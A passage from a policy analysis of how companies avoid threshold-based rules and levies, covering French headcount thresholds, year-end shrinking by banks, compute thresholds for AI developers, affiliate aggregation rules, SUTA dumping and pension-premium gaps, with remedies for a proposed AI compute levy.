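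Mikayelyan and colleagues' findings fall between the two. In social-security data for 2015 to 2022, they find no cluster of companies just below 50 employees. But when they fit a straight line to the logarithmic chart, they find on average about 4,370 more companies with 30 to 49 employees than the line predicts. If all of these had reached 50 employees, France would have had 15% more companies of at least that size in 2018. They call the effect modest and warn that something other than the legal threshold could have caused the bend in the curve.

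The spike at 49 therefore seems to be mostly false reporting, though some companies may also have grown more slowly once they reached about 30 employees. On this evidence, the estimate of 3.4% of GDP looks too high, although Askenazy and colleagues do not offer their own.

### France's 2019 reform

Supporters of the *loi PACTE*, a French business law of May 2019, cited Garicano and colleagues' work to justify it. From January 2020 the law grouped most headcount thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees. It also replaced many separate counts with the social-security headcount, an average over the months of a calendar year. Urssaf, the agency that collects social-security contributions, sends employers that figure every year. Some duties, including setting up a staff committee, still depend on the labour code's own count.

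The law firm Soulier Avocats calls the new delay the law's major change on headcounts. A company now takes on the duties covered by the delay only after five consecutive calendar years at or above the threshold, and one full year below it resets the count. Previously, 12 months above the threshold within three years were enough to trigger the main duties.

Opposition deputies Potier, Battistel and colleagues (2019) warned in *Amendement n° 702* that the reset would encourage companies to plan their avoidance over several years, and proposed a three-year delay. The National Assembly rejected the amendment. But the deputies had a point, since a company can spend four years with 52 employees, drop to 49 for the fifth and start again. It would be above the threshold 80% of the time and never take on the delayed duties. A three-year delay would still have let it do so two years in every three.

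Mikayelyan and colleagues found much the same distribution of company sizes before and after the reform. Companies near the threshold grew faster in the later years, but so did those far from it, so the strong job market is a more likely explanation than the reform. They also found no sign that companies near the threshold set up subsidiaries, replaced staff with machines or relied on trainees and apprentices, who don't count toward the total. But their data end in 2022, and a company that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would have completed its five years only at the end of 2024, so what companies do as the delay runs out is still unknown.

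Tax returns did become more truthful. In 2016, 39 companies declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49, and by 2022 the number had risen to 52. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the delay made managers less anxious about crossing the threshold, or that Urssaf's annual figure encouraged them to declare a number close to that figure. The second explanation seems more likely, because the gap began to narrow in 2018, when Urssaf started sending out the figure, two years before the delay took effect. If so, the figure did more than the delay to make returns truthful. A 2024 bill in the Sénat, the upper house, would raise the threshold from 50 employees to 100, which would presumably move the incentive to misreport there.

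### Banks at the end of the year

A figure can also be true on the counting date and misleading for the rest of the year. Bank supervisors score the world's largest banks every year on how much harm their failure would do, using measures such as size and links to other financial firms. Banks with higher scores must fund themselves with more capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses). Much of the score depends on the bank's position on a single day, usually 31 December.

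Under the international standard, the capital requirement rises in steps, generally by half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets for each 100 points of score. One step begins at 230, so a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €2.5 billion less capital if it lowered its score from 232 to 229.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in the European Central Bank working paper *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. The effect was stronger at banks with more to gain and at those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Several EU banks have repeatedly shrunk enough to lower their requirements, and a few appear to have stayed off the list of systemically important banks in some years. They did so partly by briefly holding fewer derivatives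 and lending less to other financial firms.

Some of the shrinking could be seasonal, since markets are quiet in late December, but the season is the same for every bank and doesn't explain why those with more to gain shrink more. According to Retail Banker International, the Basel Committee, which sets the international standard, says it now has evidence against the seasonal explanation.

In a levy, this would count as avoidance. It also hurts other banks, because each bank's score depends on its share of a worldwide total, so when one bank shrinks, the others' scores rise. The ECB (2023) says that mismeasurement therefore creates winners and losers. Under a cost-sharing levy, one developer's understatement similarly raises what the others owe.

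The main proposed remedy is to use averages. The Federal Reserve (2023) proposed replacing several single-date values with averages of daily or monthly values. In March 2026 it included averaging in a broader proposal that would also reduce what it calls "cliff effects", the jumps in required capital when a score crosses from one step to the next. Comments closed on 18 June 2026.

Three financial trade groups, ISDA, SIFMA and IIF (2026), want monthly averages for derivatives and quarter-end values for some cross-border claims. Banks periodically cancel out derivatives that offset each other, and the groups say daily figures would include temporary build-ups between cancellations. That is a reasonable argument for monthly figures, but an average of four quarter-ends would give a bank four dates to prepare for instead of one.

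### Compute as a cost

Some critics object specifically to compute thresholds. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that such thresholds give companies one more reason to reduce compute, a cost they would cut even without a law. He argued that a threshold based on company size works against what companies want, because they generally want to grow.

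Ball adds that because chips keep getting cheaper, a fixed threshold will eventually cover much of the industry. If lawmakers keep raising it, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute.

Developers do try to get the same result with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, released eight months after Ball's essay, took about a thirtieth of the compute set by the American threshold. But a developer that trains more efficiently can also use the saved compute to build a better model. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at several times 10^26 operations. They also suggest that OpenAI's GPT-5, from the same year, took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as the company relied more on reinforcement learning. There seems to be no public case of a developer saying it shrank a training run to stay under a legal threshold.

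A threshold has more influence on a developer whose planned run is only slightly above it. On chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation and renting for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. Cutting a planned run of 1.05 × 10^26 to 10^26 therefore saves about $7 million in rent. If staying outside the rules is worth another $10 million a year, as in the earlier example, the law more than doubles the gain from cutting the run. A developer planning 3 × 10^26 would have to drop two-thirds of the run, saving $278 million in rent. The extra $10 million would add less than 4% to that saving and would matter little compared with the loss of a better model.

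Ball's claim that companies don't try to become smaller is too strong. He acknowledges that size rules create incentive problems, and the banks in the previous section did shrink, though only briefly. Companies also have a reason to reduce headcount, because wages are a cost, just as compute is. The claim holds best for revenue, which companies rarely want to reduce for long. New York and California already combine their compute tests with a revenue test.

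Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds were meant only as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, argues that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and that testing every model for dangerous capabilities instead would crush startups. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that the filter would miss some strong models, as Ball predicted, but fewer than it would spare from testing.

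Transformer also says it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions on a model and lying to the government about it. That reply deals with misreporting, whereas Ball was writing about real reductions. It also assumes that a false figure requires a deliberate lie, but a developer near the threshold may only need to choose a low utilisation figure.

The real reductions that Ball expects would mainly be a problem for the treasury, because levy revenue would grow more slowly than the industry as training became more efficient. A government that only wanted to cover a regulator's costs could raise the rate each year or divide the costs as New York does.

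### Remedies for a compute levy

Charging only for the units above the threshold is the simplest way to remove the reward for a tiny understatement, and probably the one to adopt first. But in the opening example, a developer with 200 units would then pay $40 million instead of $80 million. To collect the same amount from it, the government would have to double the rate, and each hidden unit would save twice as much. This would shift the incentive to understate from developers near the threshold to those far above it. A low threshold limits this problem because it exempts fewer units from the levy. Duties to publish or report are harder to phase in, although lawmakers can introduce them in stages, as the EU and the states already do.

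Averaging over a period would help less with compute than with banks, because a levy on a year's total operations has no single counting date that a developer could prepare for, and a model's training total accumulates over the whole run. Averages would help where an authority would otherwise count chips or staff on a given day, since a developer could return rented chips in December and rent them again in January.

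Even when compute is totalled by year, a large run that spans New Year can stay under the threshold. A 90-day run that starts on 17 November and uses 150 units at a steady rate would use 75 units in each year. If the threshold were 100 units a year and the developer did no other training, it would owe nothing in either year.

Looking back over several years would fix this, provided that lawmakers did not copy the French design. A rule that applied only after five consecutive years above the threshold would let a developer train a very large model every other year and never pay. Under an AI levy, one year above the threshold should instead affect what a developer owes for several years. For example, a developer that uses 150, 60 and 150 units in successive years has a three-year average of 120. A levy on averages above 100 would apply to it in the third year, while a yearly test would exempt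 it in the second.

A three-year average lags behind fast growth, though. A startup that goes from 10 units to 40 and then 160 has an average of 70 and owes nothing, even though it has just trained a larger model than its rival. The highest of the last three years would work better for deciding who pays, although it would charge some developers that have really cut back. New York's compute test already has no time limit, since it covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Its revenue test counts only the preceding calendar year, so a company near $500 million has some room to move sales from December to January. The pending RAISE Act 2.0 would add a test based on three years of spending.

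New York would have so few payers that officials could not spot bunching on a chart, as the French economists did with thousands of companies, and would have to judge each figure separately. Notification before a run begins would help them do this. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research group GovAI, argues that training compute suits notification duties because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. If a developer announced 1.2 × 10^26 operations and later reported 0.98 × 10^26, officials would at least know which run to ask about. The developer might have a good explanation, such as that the model stopped improving or a cluster failed.

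The EU's notice duty misses a developer that plans to stay just below the threshold, but a duty that began lower would cover it. A sensible starting point would be 0.77 × 10^25, because, given the Commission's 30% margin, a model reported at that figure could really have reached 10^25. Some developers would then bunch below the new line, but they would have less reason to as long as a notice meant only a short form listing the planned compute, the start date and the chips booked.

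## Which companies are counted together

A developer can also get under a threshold by dividing its work among several companies. Under the earlier levy of $0.4 million for each unit of compute above 100 a year, a developer that uses 150 units owes $20 million. If it splits the work between two subsidiaries that use 75 units each, neither owes anything. This is avoidance, and an audit of either subsidiary would find nothing wrong because both can file true returns.

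Splitting a company into subsidiaries lowers its total bill only when the levy treats small payers better than large ones, through a threshold, an allowance or a rising rate. Under a flat charge on every unit, two subsidiaries would together pay as much as one company. Under an equal charge per developer, they would pay more. If four developers shared New York's $10.4 million equally, a group that owned two of them would pay $5.2 million. If the group moved both models into one company, there would be three payers and its bill would fall to $3.47 million.

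Lawmakers respond to splitting with aggregation rules, which count related companies or training runs as one. Defining "related" is difficult.

### Ownership and control

The simplest test is a percentage of shares. Lawson's *Controlled and Affiliated Service Groups*, a training chapter for US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff, describes how medium and large businesses organised as several corporations to get tax rates meant for small ones. Congress wrote rules for "controlled groups" in 1964 and extended them to pension plans in 1974. For many pension rules, all employees in such a group now count as working for one employer.

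A parent and its subsidiary form a controlled group if the parent owns at least 80% of the subsidiary. In Lawson's example, Redwood Corporation owns 90% of Bond, 80% of Greene and 65% of Teller, so Bond and Greene are in the group and Teller is not. Redwood could remove Bond from the group by selling an 11% stake, and would still control it with the remaining 79%. The IRS's *FAQs Regarding the Aggregation Rules Under Section 448(c)(2)* describes a lower threshold, more than 50%, for a small-business exemption from a limit on interest deductions. Teller would count under that rule.

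Companies with the same owners can also form a group, but the test is easy to fail. Five or fewer people must together own at least 80% of each company, and their stakes, counting only the percentage each person holds in every company, must add up to more than 50%. Lawson describes eight people who own all of two companies, each holding the same 12% or 13% of both. No five of them reach 80%, so the companies are unrelated under the rule. Two AI startups with the same eight founders could be counted as unrelated in the same way.

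Fixed ownership percentages are predictable, so companies can easily plan around them. By 1980 employers had found enough ways around the ownership tests that Congress added rules based on what companies do for each other. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions and special rules* for pensions, a company whose main business is managing another company is counted with it, no matter who owns the shares. A worker supplied by an agency counts as the client's employee for many purposes after about a year of nearly full-time work under the client's direction. The Treasury can also write further rules against avoidance through "separate organizations".

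Britain's apprenticeship levy treats companies as connected if one controls the other or the same parent controls both. Employers pay 0.5% of their wage bill, minus an allowance of £15,000 a year, so an employer with a bill of up to £3 million normally owes nothing (HMRC's manual, *ALM08050*). Connected companies share one allowance, because otherwise a company could divide its staff among subsidiaries and claim an allowance for each. Voting power and a majority of the shares are among the things that establish control, according to the British Business Bank's *Help with the Apprenticeship Levy and Employment Allowance*.

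HMRC's *Companies (part 2)* gives the example of a garden-furniture maker with a wage bill of £900,000 that owns a restaurant chain 400 miles away with a wage bill of £5 million. The two have different directors and payroll teams. If each claims an allowance, the furniture maker owes nothing and the restaurants owe £10,000, but because the companies are connected they should pay £14,500 between them. HMRC regularly sees companies miss such connections, and lists ignorance of the rules among the likely reasons. A company can therefore understate its levy by mistake as well as on purpose.

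The UK's *Finance Act 2016* counts companies together if they are connected at the beginning of the tax year. Its rule against avoidance arrangements covers deferring the levy as well as escaping it.

### Affiliates, joint projects and shared assets

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act group a developer with its affiliates by control, but neither law defines control. American securities regulators, who use nearly the same wording for affiliates, define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means. A court could borrow that definition, and a minority shareholder with strong contractual rights might then be an affiliate.

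Affiliates matter only for the $500 million revenue test. The 10^26 compute test counts the operations used to train one model, so it effectively groups by asset (the model). Data-centre rules can similarly group by site. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would deny AI data centres a tax break on new equipment, covers a "group of" structures as well as a single one, which makes the bill harder to avoid by putting up several small buildings.

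New York's act and the version of SB 53 reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) both define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of compute on a model. A model can therefore exceed the threshold even if no single company does. New York partly closes this gap by defining "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", which is a test of common purpose. SB 53 has no such definition.

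The next table applies the four tests to five arrangements that AI developers might use.

| Arrangement | Majority ownership | Control in fact | Common purpose | Same asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer rents all its chips from an unrelated company | Separate | Separate | Separate | Together, if the asset is the data centre |
| A cloud company owns 30% of the developer it serves | Separate | Depends on votes and contracts | Depends on the deal | Together, if the asset is the data centre |
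| Two independent companies train one model | Separate | Separate | Together | Together, if the asset is the model |
| Two subsidiaries of one parent train separate models | Together | Together | Together, if the parent planned the split | Separate, unless they share a data centre |
| One firm trains a model and another continues the training | Separate | Separate | Together, if they planned it | Together, if the asset is the model |

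### Rented chips and minority stakes

A levy on the compute of machines a company owns would miss a developer that rents all its chips. The state laws already avoid this because they count compute by who used it. The cloud company renting out the chips has invoices showing how many the developer rented and for how long, but only the developer knows which hours went into which model, so the developer should report the compute.

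If the law instead made each cloud company report any training run it hosted above the line, a developer could place 0.6 × 10^26 operations with each of two providers, and neither would have anything to report. *Certified Safe* suggests that providers verify their customers' identities to catch this. A levy that charged the cloud company for compute it supplied and the developer for compute it used would count every operation twice.

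The same division of records applies when the cloud company also owns a large minority stake in the developer, say 30%, but the stake raises the question of whether the two form a group. Under a percentage test, they do not. Under a control test, someone must read the contracts to find out whether the cloud company can veto a budget or a new model, whether the developer may buy chips elsewhere, and who appoints the directors. The developer should still report the compute, along with the stake and the main terms of the supply contract.

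New York's disclosure statement helps identify which companies to count together, but only for privately held developers. They must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or has in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%, so a 30% shareholder would not be listed. Securities filings would normally reveal such a stake, but not who controls which company.

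### Shared training and successive stages

Suppose two independent companies each contribute 0.6 × 10^26 operations to one model. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the state threshold, but each company's share is under it. In New York, the two very probably count as one person because they acted in concert. In California, each could argue that it isn't a frontier developer. The state could reply that they had formed a partnership, which is itself a person, but it would have to win that argument first.

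When two companies each do half of a training run, each has logs for its own share, and whoever combines the results knows that they belong to one model. The partners should name one of them to file for the whole run, and the law should hold both responsible for the total, since otherwise each could blame the other for a missing half. Under a yearly levy, if both partners reported the full 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the authority would charge for twice the compute used. It should test the threshold on the total and charge each partner for its own half.

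The US requirement that large employers offer health coverage already counts companies under common ownership together. The IRS's *Determining if an employer is an applicable large employer* gives the example of a parent that owns one company with 40 full-time employees and another with 60. Together they have 100, which is above the 50-employee threshold, so the requirement covers both, even though the smaller one would be exempt on its own. The IRS works out any penalty separately for each company.

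A parent company falls below the state compute thresholds if its two subsidiaries each train a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations. This is probably right, because those laws address the risks of a particular model. But a yearly levy on compute should count the subsidiaries together, because otherwise the group could lower its bill just by splitting the work. The parent should file for the group, since it can get both subsidiaries' logs. It should also exclude transactions within the group, as accountants do when they combine a group's accounts. Otherwise, if one subsidiary runs the chips and the other orders the work, both might report the same operations.

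The rules are harder to apply when different firms train a model in successive stages. Suppose one firm trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and publishes its parameters, and an unrelated firm continues the training with another 0.3 × 10^26. Under the state laws, the new model's total appears to include the original run, which brings it to 1.1 × 10^26. But the second firm used only 0.3 × 10^26 itself, and the first firm's model was below the threshold. Unless the firms planned this together, there may be no frontier developer.

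The European Commission's one-third rule, which makes a company responsible for a model it has modified heavily, works better. If every figure were a tenth as large, to match the EU's threshold, the second firm would be responsible because it used 37.5% as much compute as the original model. If it had used 0.25 instead of 0.3, its share would be 31%, and probably neither firm would have to notify, even though the total would still be over the threshold.

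When one firm continues training another's model, the second firm should report the total compute, because the first may not know that the training has continued. The second firm doesn't have the logs for the original run, so it would have to rely on a published figure or an estimate. Under a levy, each firm should pay only for its own stage, since charging the second for the whole 1.1 × 10^26 would count the original run twice.

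### The data-centre operator in the Wyden paper

Senator Wyden's proposed tax on data-centre receipts avoids many of these questions by charging the data centre's operator rather than the developer. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* defines the "data center operator" as, generally, whoever is responsible for running and maintaining the facility and is able to sell its services. The operator is often the legal owner, but if another company runs the site, that company would owe the tax and the owner would not. A developer that rents the chips would also owe nothing, though the operator would probably pass on some of the cost.

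With one operator per data centre, each site's receipts count once, and the operator has the invoices. But one company may run the power and cooling while another installs the servers and sells time on them. The staff's definition doesn't make clear which company would owe the tax.

The staff list several arrangements that could hide receipts. A company might run its AI service in its own data centre without billing itself, sell compute to a developer it partly owns, or commit to lease all of a data centre's servers for years before it is built. The staff therefore propose a floor on taxable receipts for the largest companies, and use these companies' relationships with data centres to decide which ones the floor covers.

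The floor would apply to any data centre that a "massive" operator owns, leases or operates. The staff suggest that an operator might count as massive if its data-centre assets cost more than $25 billion. The floor would also apply to any site where more than half of the services go to a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. Financing or guarantees that are "tantamount to being in control" would count too. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, so it would very likely have met the customer test that year.

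A large customer could spread its work to use 45% of ten sites instead of 90% of five. The operators would still owe tax on their actual receipts, so this would matter mainly where the price was artificially low, for instance because the operator owned part of the customer. The staff also don't say whether related companies would count together towards the $25 billion. If they were counted separately, a group with $40 billion of data centres could divide them between two subsidiaries so that each was below that figure.

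The tax would apply to data centres in the United States. The staff leave open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, so a corporate group could try to move the operator and the work abroad. According to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, Wyden expected to release a discussion draft in autumn 2026 that could settle some of these points.

The Salinas bill would need fewer grouping rules because it would charge one cent for each kilowatt-hour that data centres consume. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $8.8 million, however many companies used it.

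### Passive investors and unrelated businesses

Wide aggregation rules can group companies that have little to do with each other, like the furniture maker and restaurants in HMRC's example. Walker (2013), in testimony to a US House committee, objected to using the pension grouping rules for the health duty. Those rules exist to stop employers from favouring some staff in voluntary benefit plans, and she argued that applying them to a compulsory benefit could lead small firms to avoid hiring so they stay below the threshold. The Tax Adviser, a magazine for accountants, similarly complained that the rules now apply far beyond their original purpose and that most practitioners don't fully understand them.

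Lawmakers have narrowed grouping rules before. American pension law lets an employer treat divisions separately for some purposes if it has real business reasons and each division has at least 50 employees. Two companies also no longer form a group merely because each parent owns one and the law treats their child as owning both stakes. Britain first planned to let only one employer in a connected group use the apprenticeship levy allowance, which would have made many small employers pay the levy. Connected employers share the allowance instead, and Charity Tax Group's *Connected charities* explains that a group with a joint wage bill under £3 million owes nothing.

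The objection is much weaker for compute than for revenue or wages. Adding a restaurant chain or a pension fund shareholder to an AI developer's group doesn't increase the group's training compute, because neither trains models. Counting companies together mainly affects those that do train models, such as a cloud company with its own AI laboratory, and those are the companies where splitting is a real risk.

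Revenue is different because counting affiliates can greatly increase what a developer owes. In the earlier example, four developers with combined revenue of $100 billion share New York's costs in proportion to revenue. Suppose a startup that has trained a frontier model and has sales of $50 million joins them, and a cloud company with revenue of $200 billion owns 30% of the startup. If that stake amounts to control, the startup is a large frontier developer. It would owe about $5,200 based on its own sales, but about $6.9 million if the department also counted affiliates' revenue in the shares. That method would also count the same revenue twice for a group with two frontier developers.

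New York could avoid both results by using affiliates' revenue only to decide who pays, as the Act requires, and then dividing the cost in proportion to each developer's own compute. Using each developer's own revenue instead would be simpler, but it would let a group lower its share by training its models in one company and selling them through another.

The American pension rule for church organisations is a useful model for deciding when to count a minority investor with a developer. It generally groups two organisations only if one provides at least 80% of the other's operating funds and is directly involved in its day-to-day operation. An AI version might group an investor with a developer only if the investor supplies most of the developer's money or chips and has a say in what it trains. A fund with 5% of the shares would meet neither condition. A cloud company that financed the developer,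 supplied its chips and could veto its next model would meet both, and would usually have enough access to the developer's records to answer for the group's figure.

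## Mergers, spin-offs and transfers

Suppose a government charges $0.4 million for each unit of compute used in 2026 and collects the money in 2027 from companies that are training models on 1 January 2027. OldCo used 150 units in 2026, so it expects to owe $60 million. On 31 December it moves its researchers, chips and models to a new company, NewCo. OldCo owes nothing because it is not training on 1 January, and NewCo owes nothing because it used no compute in 2026. Both companies can file true returns, and the owners could repeat the move every December.

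The aggregation rules from the previous section would stop this if they counted the group's past compute as well as its present work. They would not help if OldCo sold NewCo to an unrelated buyer. To cover that case, lawmakers need a successor rule, which passes a payer's past record or liability to whoever takes over the business.

A successor rule should ensure that every unit used in 2026 is billed exactly once. If OldCo kept a small team training speech models, and the law gave NewCo a copy of OldCo's record without clearing the original, both companies would be billed for the same 150 units and would owe $120 million between them. When only part of a business moves, the rule has to divide the record. If the speech team used 50 of the 150 units, OldCo should keep those 50 and NewCo should take the other 100.

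Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by making the debt arise when a company uses the compute. OldCo would then owe $60 million for 2026 whatever it did on 31 December. But the owners could leave OldCo with the debt and no money, so the authority would still need a way to collect from someone else. Governments have faced both problems with unemployment insurance and pensions, and have tried four main solutions.

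### Unemployment records left behind

US states set most employers' unemployment insurance rates largely from the benefits paid to their former staff, so a company that lays off many people pays a higher rate. A new company has no layoff record, so it may get a lower rate than an established company with many past layoffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Unemployment Taxes and SUTA Dumping* (2005).

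Employers exploited this through "SUTA dumping", named after the State Unemployment Tax Acts. Cramer (2003), in *Unemployment Insurance*, described the practice to Congress on behalf of its investigative office, the GAO. Typically an employer set up a shell company, waited for it to earn a low rate, then moved most of its staff there. For example, in a state that taxes the first $9,000 of each worker's wages, an employer with 1,000 workers and a rate of 8% would owe $720,000 a year. If it moved everyone to a shell with a rate of 1%, it would owe $90,000 for the same people doing the same jobs.

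In other versions, a new business could buy a small company just for its low tax rate. An employer planning layoffs could also move the workers to a subsidiary, dismiss them there and close it, so that the state charged their benefits to a company that no longer paid tax.

Other employers covered much of the loss, as they would under a cost-sharing levy. One state identified 25 employer accounts that cost its fund $75 million in 2004, and as a result raised every employer's rate by 0.1 percentage points, or $9 per worker. Some of that dumping was legal at the time. In the GAO survey, more than half of the 50 state administrators who replied said dumping was or might be costing their state revenue. Fourteen states had found specific cases in the previous three years, with losses of more than $120 million, according to NELP (2015), a group that campaigns for workers' rights.

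The U.S. Congress' *SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004* made every state change its law. The new rules work in four steps:

1. If an employer transfers all or part of its business to another employer, and the two have substantially common ownership, management or control, the unemployment record for that business moves too. The state adds it to the new employer's own record. Nobody has to show why the employer made the transfer.
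2. If someone who is not yet an employer buys a business, and the state finds that the main reason was to get a lower rate, the buyer does not receive the seller's record.
3. Anyone who knowingly breaks these rules, or knowingly advises others to, faces civil and criminal penalties. Reckless disregard for the rules counts as knowledge.
4. States must have procedures for detecting transfers.

The words "all or part" matter because, according to one state official, the state did not require records to follow partial transfers before the Act. Employers there ran chains of companies with names like ABC I, ABC II and ABC III, shifting the payroll to the next one each year and leaving the bad record behind.

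To detect unreported transfers, most states adopted software from North Carolina that compares quarterly wage records and shows when a group of workers moves together from one employer's account to another's. An employer could leave a transfer off its forms, but it still had to report wages under each worker's Social Security number.

*Evaluation of State Implementation of Section 303(K), SSA*, a study by Coffey, Vroman and colleagues for the Labor Department, covers the first results. Between July 2005 and September 2006, states investigated 1,640 cases and found 787 violations. They billed employers an extra $102.3 million, about $130,000 per violation, and had collected $52.5 million of it. Employers appealed only 48 decisions, and the states won 34 of the 38 appeals decided.

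Of the 787 violations, 775 were of the automatic rule on common ownership and only 12 were of the rule on buying a company for its rate. The gap probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of rule, because cases of the second kind take longer to appear. A bought company's costs rise only when its new workers start claiming benefits. But states also said that purpose was hard to prove, because employers nearly always had some business reason for reorganising. Penalties were difficult for the same reason, since they depend on what the employer knew. States corrected many records without fining anyone, and only nine states reported a case involving an adviser.

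Coffey and colleagues concluded that it was too early to judge the Act's effect nationally, since 16 states had not yet investigated a single case. The best sign that it worked comes from one state, where the official who described the ABC companies had the impression that new accounts with common ownership fell as soon as the federal law took effect, before the state's own law did. Several states said employers could still escape by moving payroll across a state line, because the states' records were not connected.

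### Counting pension members on the same day

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which charges the per-member pension premium described earlier, has a different problem, which arises when members move between plans on the first day of the plan year. It counts members on one day, normally the day before the plan year begins, and changes during the year don't affect that year's bill. A plan that merges into another in June must still file for that year, according to PBGC's *Comprehensive Premium Filing Instructions for 2026 Plan Years*.

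Suppose Plan A has 10,000 members and Plan C has 2,000, and 4,000 members move from A to C on 1 January 2026. At $111 each, the levy on the 12,000 members should total $1,332,000, but the actual total depends on when each plan counts its members.

| Plan A counts on | Plan C counts on | Members of A | Members of C | Total premium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 31 December | 10,000 | 2,000 | $1,332,000 | Correct |
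| 1 January | 1 January | 6,000 | 6,000 | $1,332,000 | Correct |
| 1 January | 31 December | 6,000 | 2,000 | $888,000 | 4,000 people missing |
| 31 December | 1 January | 10,000 | 6,000 | $1,776,000 | 4,000 people counted twice |

PBGC wants the plans to count participants on 1 January, so that the new plan is billed at once for the people who moved. Its regulations (29 CFR part 4006) already moved Plan A's counting date in such a case. But some pension advisers thought the filing instructions could be read as leaving Plan C's date at 31 December, which would give the third row of the table. PBGC's *Miscellaneous Corrections, Clarifications, and Improvements* (2020) settled the point by stating that both dates move.

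The same rule closed a gap in mergers. The counting date doesn't move when the smaller plan's liabilities are less than 3% of the larger plan's assets, because few people would go uncounted. A consultant told PBGC that one employer was considering setting up a plan for a few employees and merging its large plan into the new one on 1 January. If the new plan had five members and the old one 10,000, the merged plan would count five people on 31 December and owe $555 instead of about $1.11 million. Since 2020 this exception has not applied when the larger plan merges into the smaller one.

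Employers used another exception to cut the premium on underfunding. From 2014, a plan that paid out all its benefits and closed owed no such premium for its final year. Some employers moved most of the members to a new plan, then closed the old one. For example, an underfunded plan with 10,000 members might owe the maximum of $7.51 million at 2026 rates. If the employer moved 9,000 of them to a new plan on 1 October and then closed the old plan, the old plan would owe nothing on its underfunding and the new plan would owe three months' worth, about $1.7 million, even though PBGC insured those 9,000 people all year. The 2020 rule denies the exemption to any plan that moves out more than about 3% of its assets in its final year.

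Mercer's *PBGC regulations put the kibosh on spin-term premium reductions* (2020) calls this tactic "once-popular" and says the rule definitively ended it. PBGC doesn't say how much money it lost or recovered. It described its reading as a clarification of the old rules, which let it challenge past filings too, and it contacted some employers about their 2018 premiums. Mercer noted that the 2014 text arguably gave no direct support for that reading, so it was unclear whether courts would agree. Employers had relied on the existing wording, and several asked PBGC to apply the new wording only from then on. Their complaint was reasonable, because the main advantage of a mechanical rule is that payers can work out the answer beforehand, and PBGC gave up some of that advantage to recover old premiums.

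The rule still has gaps. It moves Plan C's date only if the transfer falls at the start of Plan C's own year. If that year begins on 1 July, Plan A drops the 4,000 people in January and Plan C doesn't count them until the end of June. As the rule is worded, nobody seems to pay for them for six months, which would cost PBGC about $222,000. Three commenters also asked PBGC to cover deals made on the last day of the previous year. PBGC said the idea merited study but needed public comment first. The premium changes in PBGC's *Miscellaneous Corrections, Clarifications, and Improvements* (2025) do not include it.

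### Deals made to evade or avoid

Two other parts of American pension law, both concerning liabilities much larger than a yearly premium, let courts look at why a company made a deal. When an underfunded single-employer plan ends, the employer and its controlled group owe PBGC the shortfall. When an employer leaves a plan it shares with other employers, it owes a share of that plan's shortfall, known as withdrawal liability.

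Section 4069 of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) covers single-employer pension plans. If a principal purpose of a company's deal was to evade liability for a plan, and the plan ends within five years, the company is liable as if it still sponsored the plan. Section 4212(c) covers pension plans shared by several employers. If a principal purpose of a transaction was to "evade or avoid" liability for withdrawing from such a plan, the court applies the law as though the transaction had not happened.

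In *Santa Fe Pacific v. Central States* (1994), which concerned a parent company's sale of its trucking business, a federal appeals court held that a company can be held liable if avoiding liability to a pension fund was one of the reasons that weighed heavily in a deal, even if it was not the main one. This helps pension funds considerably, because a company that also had a sound commercial reason to sell can still lose.

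The PBGC's dispute with Renco, an industrial holding company, shows how timing can be evidence of evasion. Renco owned RG Steel, which had underfunded pension plans. In January 2012 Renco sold 24.5% of RG Steel to an investment firm, which reduced Renco's stake to below 80% and so removed RG Steel from its controlled group. RG Steel filed for bankruptcy about four months later. The PBGC sued, alleging that Renco had sold the stake to evade the pension debt and had misled the agency so that it would not end the plans before the sale closed. Renco eventually settled and took responsibility for the plans.

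*Sun Capital* (2013) exposed a weakness in the remedy. Two private equity funds bought Scott Brass, a metal manufacturer, with one taking 70% and the other 30%, so neither reached the 80% threshold. The company failed, and its shared pension plan claimed $4.5 million from the funds, arguing that they had split the purchase to avoid liability. The appeals court rejected that argument because the law required it to disregard the transaction, and without the purchase the funds would have owned nothing. The court would not invent a different purchase in which one fund held 80%.

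The remedy fits OldCo much better. If a court disregarded the move to NewCo, OldCo would again be the company that trains models and would owe its $60 million. The remedy would fit badly if two companies had set up separate training arms from the start to stay below a threshold, because the court would have no earlier arrangement to restore.

There are no good figures on how much avoidance the two sections prevent. They have produced some recoveries and settlements, and buyers' lawyers check for them, which probably stops some deals that never become public. But enforcement is slow. The *Sun Capital* funds bought Scott Brass in 2007, and the litigation over other grounds for liability ended in the funds' favour more than twelve years later. A regulator with a yearly budget of about $10 million could not fight many cases like that.

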